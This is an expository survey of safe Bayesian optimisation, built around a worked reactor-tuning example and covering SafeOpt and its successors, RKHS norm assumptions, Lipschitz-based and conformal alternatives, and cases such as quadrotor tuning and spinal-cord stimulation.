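Suppose the reactor has settings from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Let g be its safety margin, which must not be negative, and f the gain in yield over setting 0. The first test, at setting 0, gives g = 1 and f = 0. Both GPs have η = ℓ = 1, measurements have no noise, and β is 2. The later measurements in the table are invented for illustration.

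| Test | Safe set before the test | Setting tested | Lower bound on the margin | Measured margin | Measured gain in yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (given) | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | to be measured | to be measured |

After the first test, the lower bound on the margin is exp(−x²/2) − 2√(1 − exp(−x²)), which is positive up to x = 0.47. Any setting from 0 to 0.4 could still have the highest yield, and the search tests 0.4 next because the interval is widest there.

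The margin at 0.4 has hardly fallen, so the safe set extends to 0.9. Settings below 0.4 are no longer maximisers, because their upper bounds on yield are at most 0.27 and setting 0.4 has already achieved 0.3. The third test shows that the margin is falling quickly, so the safe set grows by only one setting, to 1.0. The predicted margin at 1.1 is 0.003, but its lower bound is −0.10. The remaining maximisers are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

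These tests carry some risk even if the model is exactly right. The second had a 0.8% chance of overheating the reactor, and the third had a 1.1% chance. A larger β would reduce such risks but slow the search. With β = 3, the first safe set would end at 0.3.

*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) notes that the safe set can also be used to assess risk. With a threshold of zero, a setting counts as safe for any β up to μ/σ, which was 2.4 for the second test and 2.3 for the third.

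The original SafeOpt also used a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast g can change. With L = 2, a margin of 1 at setting 0 means every setting up to 0.5 is safe. If the chosen L is too small, the search may run unsafe tests, and if it is too large, the safe set hardly grows. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped L and took all three sets directly from the GP, as in the steps above. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that this version keeps the safety guarantee but found it difficult to prove that it explores everything it could.

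### Searches that allow unsafe tests

An ordinary Bayesian search might test the setting with the highest upper bound on yield. After the first test in the example, this is setting 2, which is furthest from the data and has a 45% risk of overheating.

Constrained Bayesian optimisation takes the risk of failure into account but still allows risky tests, because only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint. A 2014 method by Gelbart, Snoek and Adams weights the expected improvement in performance by the probability of success, as some of the searches that learn from failures do. In the example, this score is highest at setting 1.1, where the risk is 26%.

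A strict risk limit on every test can make such a method more cautious. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) divided a total risk of 10% over 100 tests, which limited each test to a risk of 0.1% and corresponds to a multiplier of about 3.1. The constrained method failed to find the best point, which they attributed to the strict limit. Expected improvement also limits the method because it doesn't account for the benefit of enlarging the safe set. A setting expected to perform poorly therefore scores low, even if testing it would make better settings available.

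### What the guarantee covers

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved two things about SafeOpt-MC that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the user chooses:

- Every test in the whole search is safe.
- After a finite number of tests, the recommended setting is within ε of the reachable optimum.

The reachable optimum is the best performance in the region that a safe search could explore from its starting points. This region initially contains only the starting points. It then expands to include every setting that the constant L could be used to prove safe if g were known to within ε throughout the current region. This step repeats until no more settings can be added. The best safe setting overall may lie outside the final region. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines a similar region using only the GP posterior, without L.

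The proof uses a β calculated from the assumed bound on the functions' RKHS norm. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead set β to 2, which they say roughly limits the risk of each test but not of the whole search.

The number of tests in the second guarantee is the smallest n for which

n / (β²γ) ≥ C (R + 1) / ε²

Here R is the number of reachable settings (calculated with ε = 0), γ is the most information that n tests could provide about the functions, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/σₙ²). For 11 reachable settings, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ε = 0.1 and β = 2, the formula gives more than 19,000 tests. An engineer could learn as much by testing each setting a few times, so the result proves that the search eventually succeeds but is not useful for planning an experiment.

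### Quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt-MC on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways and settle there. The first search tuned two gains of a simple controller. A controller counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the initial one. In 30 flights, the search found a controller with a fast, smooth response, and performance never fell below the safety threshold. If the flights were independent, 30 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The printed safety formula needs correcting before reuse because it counts cost as negative, so it rejects even the initial controller.

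The second search tuned a more complicated controller and at first used the same kind of safety rule, based only on tracking error. More aggressive controllers tracked the target better, so the rule classified them as safe. But they also amplified measurement noise, and the search ended in a serious crash.

The team then added a second safety function, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. With both limits, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings and improved performance by increasing the damping instead. The theorem covers only the safety functions that the engineers choose to measure, so the crash did not contradict it.

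In a third task, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre. The team treated speed as a context, an input that the GP takes into account but the search cannot choose. They used data from flights at 1 m/s to identify settings that would be safe at slightly higher speeds, then used data from those faster flights to prepare the next increase. The drone reached 1.8 m/s before a further increase would have broken the limit on tracking error. The best settings changed from aggressive at low speed to gentler at high speed.

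### Separate stages for exploring and optimising

SafeOpt picks the widest interval across functions that may have different units. If one function is a temperature in degrees and the other a force in newtons, changing the force to millinewtons makes its intervals a thousand times wider and can change which setting the search tests next. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions. StageOpt, by Sui and colleagues, avoids most of the problem by first testing only expanders until the safe set stops growing, then looking for the best setting inside it with an ordinary Bayesian search.

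Separating the two stages also lets each use a different kind of feedback. A doctor could first ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable, and later ask which of two treatments works better.

Sui and colleagues compared the algorithms on 30 random combinations of functions over a grid of 625 points, with 10 starting points for each. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner. They also used StageOpt in a clinical experiment to find patterns of spinal cord stimulation that improved the grip of a patient paralysed in all four limbs. Bad patterns can be painful or interfere with rehabilitation.

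The patient, who had a 32-channel electrode, took part in 564 trials over ten weeks. Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 trials its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice.

The safety record is impressive, but it comes from one patient. The method also assumes, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same. Ten weeks of grip exercises alone could have improved the patient's grip, which would make later patterns look better than earlier ones.

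### Exploring only towards a goal

Mapping the whole safe region wastes tests if the best setting is far from its boundary. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, presents GoOSE, an add-on that makes an existing search safe. The existing search suggests a setting, and GoOSE allows the test if the setting is in the safe set. Otherwise, GoOSE tests safe settings that would help establish whether the suggestion is safe.

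GoOSE keeps two sets of settings. The pessimistic set contains the settings that the lower bounds prove safe, and GoOSE tests only these. The optimistic set contains the settings that could be safe if g were as high as the upper bounds allow. When a suggestion drops out of the optimistic set, GoOSE discards it and gets another from the search. Its safety guarantee is like SafeOpt's, and in the worst case it explores the same reachable region.

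In simulated searches with one and two inputs, GoOSE came closer to the optimum on average than SafeOpt or StageOpt with the same number of tests. The benchmark favoured GoOSE because Turchetta and colleagues used the same function for performance and safety. The best setting therefore also had the largest safety margin, so tests on the safety boundary were mostly wasted. In many engineering problems, the best setting is close to the safety limit, and GoOSE's advantage could then be much smaller.

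Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover crossing Mars, using real terrain maps from 16 locations. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25° to be cautious. To find a first safe path, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as an older method that ignores the destination. A competing goal-directed method needed 38% and required much less travel during exploration, but it is not guaranteed to find a path.

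*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the pessimistic and optimistic sets to environments where an action can have several outcomes. The method adds a state to either set only if the agent can safely reach it and return.

### Limiting the total loss

SafeOpt's second guarantee covers only the final recommendation, so the settings it tests before then may perform badly. This matters when the system has to do useful work during the search. Regret measures the total shortfall from the best setting over all tests. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) proved the first bounds for safe GP searches in which regret grows more slowly than the number of tests, so the average shortfall tends to zero.

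The SGP-UCB algorithm first tests random settings from a set known to be safe. It then repeatedly chooses the setting in its current safe set with the highest upper bound on performance. Its benchmark is the best setting anywhere whose safety value is at least ε above the threshold, even if SafeOpt could not reach that setting.

The stronger result requires a much better starting set. If the safety function is a quadratic polynomial of three inputs, ten suitable safe settings are enough. For a squared-exponential kernel, the required number grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The proof relies on functions from such a kernel being so smooth that their values in a small region largely determine them elsewhere, which is a strong assumption when the measurements are real and noisy and the kernel is imperfect.

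Amani and colleagues simulated searches of 500 tests among 100 settings. SGP-UCB had the lowest regret of the safe algorithms when the starting set was large but did poorly when it was small. StageOpt did well with starting sets of intermediate size. They say that the constants in all existing guarantees are too loose to show which algorithm is best, so users have to compare them by experiment.

### Reducing the computation

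A grid with 100 values for each of three controller gains has a million settings. SafeOpt calculates bounds for all of them, and finding the expanders takes even longer because each candidate needs its own updated GP. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes a 2017 version that avoids a full grid by moving groups of candidate points through the safe set.

Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, rewrite the search for maximisers and expanders as ordinary optimisation problems. They solve these with pattern search, which looks at a few points around the current one and uses smaller steps when it finds no improvement. In a simulation, they tuned three gains of a motor-driven positioning system:

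| Method | Computing time | Iterations | Final cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 1,000 grid points | 14 s | 4 | 7.0 |
| SafeOpt, 2,500 grid points | 56 s | 5 | 4.3 |
| Pattern search | 17 s | 8 | 3.4 |

Pattern search gave a better result than the finer grid in less than a third of the time, but it used eight iterations instead of five, which may explain part of the improvement. On a physical machine, the three extra tests could easily take longer than the 39 seconds of computing time it saved. Zagorowska and colleagues left the solver's effect on the safety guarantee for future work.

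### Safe regions across a gap

Suppose the reactor overheats at settings from 1.1 to 3.5 but is safe again at setting 4, where the yield is much higher. SafeOpt would never test setting 4. After the three tests in the example, the model's prediction there is almost the same as the prior, with a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. So the lower bound is about −2, and further tests between 0 and 1 would hardly change it.

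The version with a Lipschitz constant cannot cross a gap either. If L and the margin at one setting are enough to prove that a distant setting is safe, they are also enough to prove that every setting in between is safe, so no unsafe gap separates the two. With several inputs, the search may be able to go around an unsafe region, but only if a safe route exists.

*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) proves a limit on how far from its data such a search can expand. The theorem bounds the probability that a new input is safe, using the largest kernel value between that input and the data. In one example, with 10 noisy observations, a length scale of 0.126 and β = 2, no input more than 0.56 from every data point can enter the safe set. The two safe regions in this example are more than 0.7 apart, so the search stays in the region where it started.

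The limit depends on the amount of data. With 100 observations, the same calculation gives a distance of about 0.72, so the theorem alone might no longer exclude the second region. But the theorem gives a worst-case bound, and the paper found that GP models explore less than it allows.

The simplest remedy is to give the search a safe starting point in each region, if an expert knows one. For dynamical systems, *GoSafe* (2021) can find other regions by interrupting trials before they become dangerous.

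### Borrowing data from a similar system

*Global Safe Sequential Learning* presents a transfer-learning method that uses data from a related source system, such as a simulation or an earlier prototype. A multi-output GP models the source and the new system together, using a kernel that captures the correlation between them. If the source was safe on the far side of a gap between safe regions, the model may classify the new system as safe there without a chain of tests across the gap. In the paper's experiments, the method explored several separate safe regions and needed less data from the new system.

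To see how much depends on the correlation, suppose an older reactor had a safety margin of exactly 1 at setting 4. If the two reactors' margins both have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the new reactor's margin at that setting has mean ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). The lower bound with β = 2 is therefore

ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.03, so setting 4 enters the safe set with a stated risk of 2%. For ρ = 0.8 it is −0.4, so the search does not test setting 4. If the model uses ρ = 0.9 but the true correlation is 0.5, the actual risk of the first test at setting 4 is 28%.

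An engineer can estimate ρ from the tests between 0 and 1, where both reactors have data. But the model then assumes that the reactors are just as similar at setting 4, which these tests cannot check. The method also assumes plentiful source data. It saves computing time by calculating the source's part of the covariance matrix once and reusing it.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* applies a similar idea to mobile networks. To tune the tilt of a new antenna, its algorithm, CoSBO, first compares how that antenna and several others respond to changes in beam width. It then takes ten points from the tilt model of the most similar antenna, adds them to the new antenna's model and runs SafeOpt-MC. In one illustrated run, which tuned beam width rather than tilt, the borrowed points created three separate safe regions, and the search explored all three.

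The researchers simulated 15 networks, with ten starting points for each. CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week in a real network because each test may take a day. The two methods performed about equally on beam width. Borrowing from the least similar antenna gave no advantage but did not slow the search. These comparisons measure signal quality and data rates, not how many unsafe settings each method tried.

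CoSBO gives less weight to data from less similar antennas by adding the measured correlation as an extra input to the GP, with the value 1 for the new antenna's own data. This discount may be too small. If the kernel for this input is squared-exponential with a length scale of 1, like the rest of the model, the GP treats data from an antenna with a correlation of 0.15 as if the correlation were 0.70. The paper suggests requiring a minimum correlation in future versions, which would prevent the search from using such data to classify a distant setting as safe.

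## When the guarantees of safe Bayesian optimisation fail

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if its confidence bounds contain the true safety function at every setting and in every round. To obtain such bounds, the proofs assume an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that a given kernel can build. If the assumed limit is too low, the search can run unsafe tests that its model predicts are almost certainly safe.

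### The norm behind the proofs

To build a function from a kernel, centre a copy of the kernel on each of several inputs xᵢ and add up the copies with weights αᵢ. The sum f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) has the norm

‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The RKHS contains all such sums and their limits. Large or rapid changes make the norm larger. With the squared-exponential kernel and η = ℓ = 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 has a norm of at least 2.25 if it does so over a distance of 1, and at least 4.1 over a distance of 0.5.

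The norm also depends on the kernel. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) give the norm of sin(2πx) as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three different Matérn kernels. A value of B is therefore meaningful only for a specific kernel with fixed hyperparameters.

With noiseless measurements, B leads directly to an error bound. The posterior mean μ has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the data, and every x satisfies

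|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − ‖μ‖²)

In the reactor example, the single test at setting 0 measured a safety margin of 1, and ‖μ‖ is also 1. At setting 1 the predicted margin is 0.607, with a standard deviation of 0.795. If B is 1.2, the margin there is at least 0.08 and the setting is safe. If B is 1.3, the lower bound is −0.05 and the reactor might overheat.

The formula also shows that an engineer who fixes the multiplier β at 2 is implicitly assuming a bound B on the norm, and that this bound changes as data arrive. After the first test, B is √5, or about 2.24. After the first three tests of the earlier SafeOpt example, it is 2.54.

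### From the norm to β

With noisy measurements, the error has two parts. Let λ be the noise variance that the modeller enters in the GP formulas, which need not equal the real one. The posterior mean smooths the data, so it could miss f(x) by up to Bσ(x) even if the measurements happened to contain no error. The noise values ε can shift it by at most another

σ(x) √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε / λ)

Both parts are multiples of σ(x), and β is the sum of their coefficients. The last step of the proof replaces the unknown noise with a bound that holds in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

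Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe a bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan as the one that analyses of SafeOpt use most often:

β = B + R √(2(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R is the noise level, and the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. I is the information gain, written as γ in the earlier formula for the number of tests. The formula requires λ to be at least 1 for a positive definite kernel such as the squared-exponential, and above 1 for other kernels.

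With R = 0.1, I = 10 and δ = 1%, the second term is 0.56. The multiplier is therefore 1.56 if B is 1 and 5.56 if B is 5. Suppose the model predicts a safety margin of 0.6 at some setting, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lower bound is 0.29 if B is 1 and −0.51 if B is 5, so whether the setting counts as safe depends on B, even with the same data.

The condition on λ is easy to overlook. The real noise variance in this example is at most 0.01, and a modeller would naturally enter that value, but the formula doesn't cover it. For λ below 1, Fiedler and colleagues give a version that amounts to

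β = B + (R/√λ) √(2(I + ln(1/δ)))

with I calculated from the tests actually made. For λ = 0.01 and the same I, the multiplier rises to 6.4 for B = 1 and 10.4 for B = 5. (Their printed formula for the bound they recommend lacks a square root over a determinant. The slip makes β larger than necessary, which is the safe direction.)

These bounds treat the function as fixed and only the noise as random, whereas the joint bounds of Lederer and colleagues treat the function as a draw from the GP. Neither kind of guarantee replaces the other, because a draw from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel almost always has an infinite norm.

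### Multipliers chosen by hand

The theoretical values of the multiplier β are often so large that the search cannot expand, so engineers pick a constant instead. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that used 2, 3 or 4. They knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a value of β supported by the algorithm's proof.

To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function left the confidence band at one or more points in an average of 27% of the data sets. The rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. According to the paper, all the measurements lay between 0 and 1 but the check covered the range from −2 to 2, so many of these failures may have occurred far from the data, where a safe search would not go.

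Running the search itself is a better test of safety. Fiedler and colleagues ran several versions of it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, all again with a norm of 10. The middle columns show Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with a β calculated from B.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that could not start | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
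| Runs with an unsafe test | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

The last row shows how far the recommended setting rises above the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible rise. With the correct B, none of a million runs was unsafe, although δ allowed 1%. This caution also kept the method from starting in almost a third of the runs. Doubling B more than doubled the share of runs that failed to start. Dividing B by four made 13.4% of the runs on the worst function unsafe.

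Engineers would therefore need a fairly accurate B, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to obtain one. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies that penalises high frequencies heavily. This description helps with intuition, but they knew of no practical case where someone had used it to derive a value for B from knowledge of a real system. Engineers can't tune B by trial and error either, because even the first test has to be safe.

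### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the GP from the safety decision. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, the limit on slope that the original SafeOpt also used, and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a test at x′ with result y, it adds every setting x to the safe set that satisfies

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ threshold

The true value at x′ is at least y − E, and the function cannot fall by more than L·|x − x′| between x′ and x, so the true value at x is at least y − E − L·|x − x′|. If L and E are correct, every test is certain to be safe. The GP is still used to choose which safe setting to test next, so β becomes a tuning parameter that does not affect safety.

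For a reactor with L = 2, E = 0.1 and a measured margin of 1 at setting 0, the method classifies every setting up to 0.45 as safe. But if the margin actually falls at a rate of 3, it is −0.35 at setting 0.45, so that setting is unsafe. The guarantee now depends on choosing L correctly instead of B.

The proof already guaranteed the zero violations in the table, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. The result therefore doesn't show how well LoSBO works in practice. They argue for LoSBO on the grounds that engineers understand a maximum rate of change much better than an RKHS norm. That is convincing for a slowly heating tank, but less so for a controller near the edge of stability, where a tiny change in a setting can greatly affect safety. A system that multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step settles down, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001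 diverges.

A smaller problem is that even bounded noise can cause false alarms. If a safe setting lies just above the threshold, noise can push its reading below and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise bound E to avoid this. They also concede that there is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO searches a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three inputs. Its safe set is a union of balls around the tested settings, so an ordinary optimiser can search each ball without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues do this in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, and the same safety proof applies to it.

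### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements can show that B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, is too small. The smallest norm of any function that fits the first two reactor tests in the SafeOpt example is 1.00. Adding the third test raises it to 1.56, which would rule out a B of 1.5. But Wenzel and colleagues note that finite data generally give only lower bounds on the norm, while safety needs an upper bound.

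*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) bridges this gap by using random functions to estimate B. In each round, its algorithm generates 1,000 functions that fit the measurements to within the noise and computes their norms. It discards nearly 80 of the largest norms and takes the next largest as B, unless a neural network's estimate is higher. The number discarded comes from the scenario approach, a method from control theory for calculating how well a limit drawn from random samples will hold for a new sample.

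In a test on 200 functions with known norms between 1 and 10, the estimated norm was too low twice. Tokmak and colleagues then used their method to tune controllers in six simulated tasks with up to eight parameters, without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often failed with a small guess for B, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander, while a large guess mostly made it too cautious or stopped it early. Tokmak and colleagues' method also tuned a real pendulum in 30 experiments, all of them safe.

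With the settings in these experiments, the theorem guarantees a fully safe search with a probability of only about 89%, at 99% confidence. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the function. Their software draws the random functions' extra weights uniformly between −1 and 1, but a real robot's safety function need not resemble the functions this produces. Most of the test functions with known norms were generated in a similar way, so they could not reveal this problem.

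Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the norm by extrapolation. As measurements become denser, the norm of the interpolating curve rises towards the true norm at a rate that depends on the function's smoothness. Their first algorithm fits this trend and estimates its limit, and their second estimates an upper bound. Both came very close to the true norm on functions where it was known. They describe the second as always giving an upper bound, but their table includes one estimate that is slightly too low, 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880.

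The method needs noiseless measurements on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. A safe search cannot supply them, since many of those points might be unsafe. The paper's main application avoids this problem because the unknown function is a controller for a chemical reactor, and engineers can calculate its output on a computer as often as they like. They can then use the norm to check a faster approximation of the controller. Norm estimation is already practical for designed functions like this one.

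Another option is to do without the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* describes a search that draws whole functions from a model, adjusts each to fit the measurements and uses the lowest and highest sampled values at each setting as its bounds. For 100 settings and one function, the search needs about 2,300 samples to give 99% confidence that the bounds contain the true function with 90% probability. The sampled functions may have jumps, which the usual smooth kernels rule out. The guarantee again requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the samples, and it applies to each round separately, so the risks can add up over a search.

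### Kernels fitted to the same data

The standard proofs assume that the kernel is fixed before the first measurement. They no longer apply if an engineer refits the length scale after every test, because the data that define the safe set then also determine how far it extends. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 report of safety violations caused by misspecified hyperparameters and list many studies that kept them fixed. Fixing the hyperparameters removes their dependence on the data but doesn't ensure that the chosen values are right, and Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

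If the length scale is too long, a B that was right for a shorter one will also be too small. The function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1, for example, has a norm of at least 1.5 for ℓ = 0.5, 2.25 for ℓ = 1 and 4.1 for ℓ = 2.

Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long. It made an unsafe test in 12.57% of all runs, according to the text, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the 1% that δ allowed. LoSBO's safety does not depend on the length scale.

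A recent response, *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026), gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. For a GP with Gaussian noise, this has the same effect as increasing the noise variance from σₙ² to σₙ²/α. The algorithm lowers α when prediction errors exceed the model's predicted uncertainty and raises it again as the predictions improve.

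Tempering only partly corrects for a wrong length scale. Suppose the reactor's true length scale is 1, the model uses 2, and the noise variance is 0.01. After one test at setting 0 that measured a margin of 1, the model's estimated risk of overheating at setting 1 is 3.4%. Tempering with α = 0.1 raises the estimate to 6.9%, but a model with the true length scale would give 23%.

Li and Luo prove regret bounds that hold even when the kernel's hyperparameters change during the search. The proofs cover a fixed α, and regret for the adaptive version remains an open problem. The bounds don't guarantee safety, and the illustration uses an ordinary search with no safety constraint. With α = 0.1, that search found the highest peak of a test function within ten rounds because the larger uncertainty made it explore more widely. In a safe search, the larger uncertainty would mostly shrink the safe set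 instead.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) changes how a GP learns from data. A standard GP scores each function separately, whereas this method scores the average prediction of a collection of functions, so it can keep several explanations at once. When the data came from two different curves, the standard GP predicted values between them, while the new method represented both branches. This could be useful for a system that switches between two modes, but the evidence so far covers only prediction quality, and nobody has yet used the method to build a safe search with a guarantee.

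### Functions outside the model

The true function may not belong to the RKHS. Every function in the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS is infinitely smooth, so a safety margin with a kink, for instance where a relief valve opens, lies outside it. Theorists describe such cases by ε, the largest gap between the true function and some function f* in the RKHS.

An error of ε in the model can become a larger error in the predictions, because the GP fits this error as part of the signal and spreads it to other inputs. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) bounds the prediction error at an input x by three terms. The first comes from noise and the second is σ(x) times the norm of f*, and both shrink with more data. The third does not shrink, and is about (Λ + 1)ε, where Λ measures how strongly the fitting method amplifies the model error.

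Earlier theory allowed Λ to grow with the square root of the model's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit. Maran and Szepesvári prove that the growth is only logarithmic for some kernels with one input. Growth in Λ can remove a safety guarantee. If ε is 0.1, the earlier lower bound of 0.29 falls to 0.09 when Λ = 1, and the setting remains safe, but it falls to −0.11 when Λ = 3.

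This result does not directly apply to a safe search, because it assumes inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas a safe search clusters its tests where its model already predicts that the function is safe. Ordinary squared-exponential kernels also do not automatically meet the result's condition on the kernel, although periodic versions do. The engineer would also have to know ε.

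Maran and Szepesvári bound regret for searches that choose their own tests. In older work, misspecification added about √I · ε to the regret bound per test, where I is the information gain. Maran and Szepesvári's algorithm reduces this to about ε, apart from constants and logarithms. Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, analyse searches in which a language model has written the GP model. They likewise find that the total regret from misspecification grows in proportion to the number of tests in the worst case.

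None of these regret bounds limits the number of unsafe tests. A search could overheat the reactor three times in its first ten tests, then settle on an excellent setting and still have low average regret after a thousand tests.

### Noise with heavy tails

The formula for β assumes that large measurement errors are as rare as under a normal distribution and that R is the same at every setting. Network delays and radar readings often have heavier tails. When engineers tune a controller, the noise may also depend strongly on the setting, since an aggressive controller can make a robot shake.

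Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, handle both problems with the scenario approach. In each round, their algorithm draws a large number of noise values from a model of the noise and takes the largest as the limit for that round. Their β is

β = B + √(c/λ) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²)

Here ε̄ₜ is the limit for round t, and c is a number below 1 that depends on the kernel matrix. For one safety function and a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, at 99% confidence, the algorithm needs 508 draws in the first round and about 1,100 in the twentieth.

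This generality makes the bounds wider. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 and λ = 1, the noise term reaches about 1.5 after 20 tests if c is close to 1. The usual formula gave 0.56 with an information gain of 10.

Tokmak and colleagues prove that their search is safe, which sets this work apart from the results on regret, but one step in the proof is weak. It limits the chance that the noise exceeds its limit to 1% in each round, then assumes that the limits for all rounds hold together with 99% probability. Over 20 independent rounds, the chance that at least one fails could be 18%. The sum in the formula leaves some slack that may absorb such a failure, but choosing a smaller risk per round would be more cautious.

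The method also requires a noise model that is accurate in its tails, but an engineer with 30 repeated measurements has little information about errors that occur once in a thousand measurements. The formula still contains B, the assumed norm, so the search is as sensitive to that assumption as before.

### Limiting the share of unsafe tests

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up the goal of avoiding every unsafe test. In return, they need no assumption about the safety function. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe tests in a search of T tests below a chosen rate α:

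(number of unsafe tests) / T ≤ α

Online conformal prediction adjusts a model's error bars according to how often its past predictions failed. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version that adjusts β using a running score. An unsafe test raises the score by η(1 − α) and a safe test lowers it by ηα, where η is a step size and the algorithm uses its own internal target for α. A higher score means a larger β and a smaller safe set. With α = 10%, nine safe tests cancel one unsafe test. If failures continue, the search can return to the settings known to be safe at the start, which lowers the failure rate.

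The limit holds with certainty when the safety measurements have no noise. Noise can make an unsafe test look safe, so the algorithm counts a test as safe only if the reading clears the threshold by a margin. The limit then holds with probability 1 − δ, and the engineer has to know how heavy the tails of the noise can be.

In a search of 50 tests, SAFE-BOCP with α = 10% permits five unsafe ones, whereas SafeOpt with δ = 10% guarantees that, if its assumptions hold, at least nine out of ten searches contain no unsafe test. SAFE-BOCP's guarantee holds for any safety function, but it counts a slightly excessive temperature and an explosion as one violation each. It also allows a series of early failures if enough safe tests follow.

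Zhang and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a company wants to limit how many of the molecules it tries on patients have side effects. Such a limit is useful if the side effects are mild, but it would not be acceptable for a reactor, where a single violation could destroy the plant.

### Why data alone cannot certify an untested setting

After three tests, the reactor search was about to try setting 1.0. The model predicted a margin of 0.151 there, with a standard deviation of 0.022, which put the risk of overheating at about two in a trillion. Yet the reactor would overheat at that setting under some functions that fit all three measurements exactly.

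To construct one, start with the posterior mean and add a multiple of the posterior covariance with setting 1.0. The added curve is zero at all three tested settings, so the sum still fits the data. By changing the multiple, we can give the function any value v at setting 1.0. Its norm is then

√(‖μ‖² + (v − μ(x))² / σ(x)²)

and no function that fits the data and takes the value v there has a smaller one. A margin of zero requires a norm of 7.1. If the engineer knows that B is below 7.1, setting 1.0 is certainly safe. Without that knowledge, the three measurements are equally compatible with a safe reactor and one that overheats. More tests can raise the norm that a dangerous function would need, but as long as σ(x) is positive, some such function exists.

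The same reasoning applies to every algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is run on a reactor that is safe at every setting, and it chooses to test a new setting x. Suppose a second reactor matches the first at all the settings tested so far but overheats at x. The algorithm would receive the same data from the second reactor, so it would also test x there and overheat the reactor. An algorithm that chooses at random would, given the same data, test x with the same probability on both reactors.

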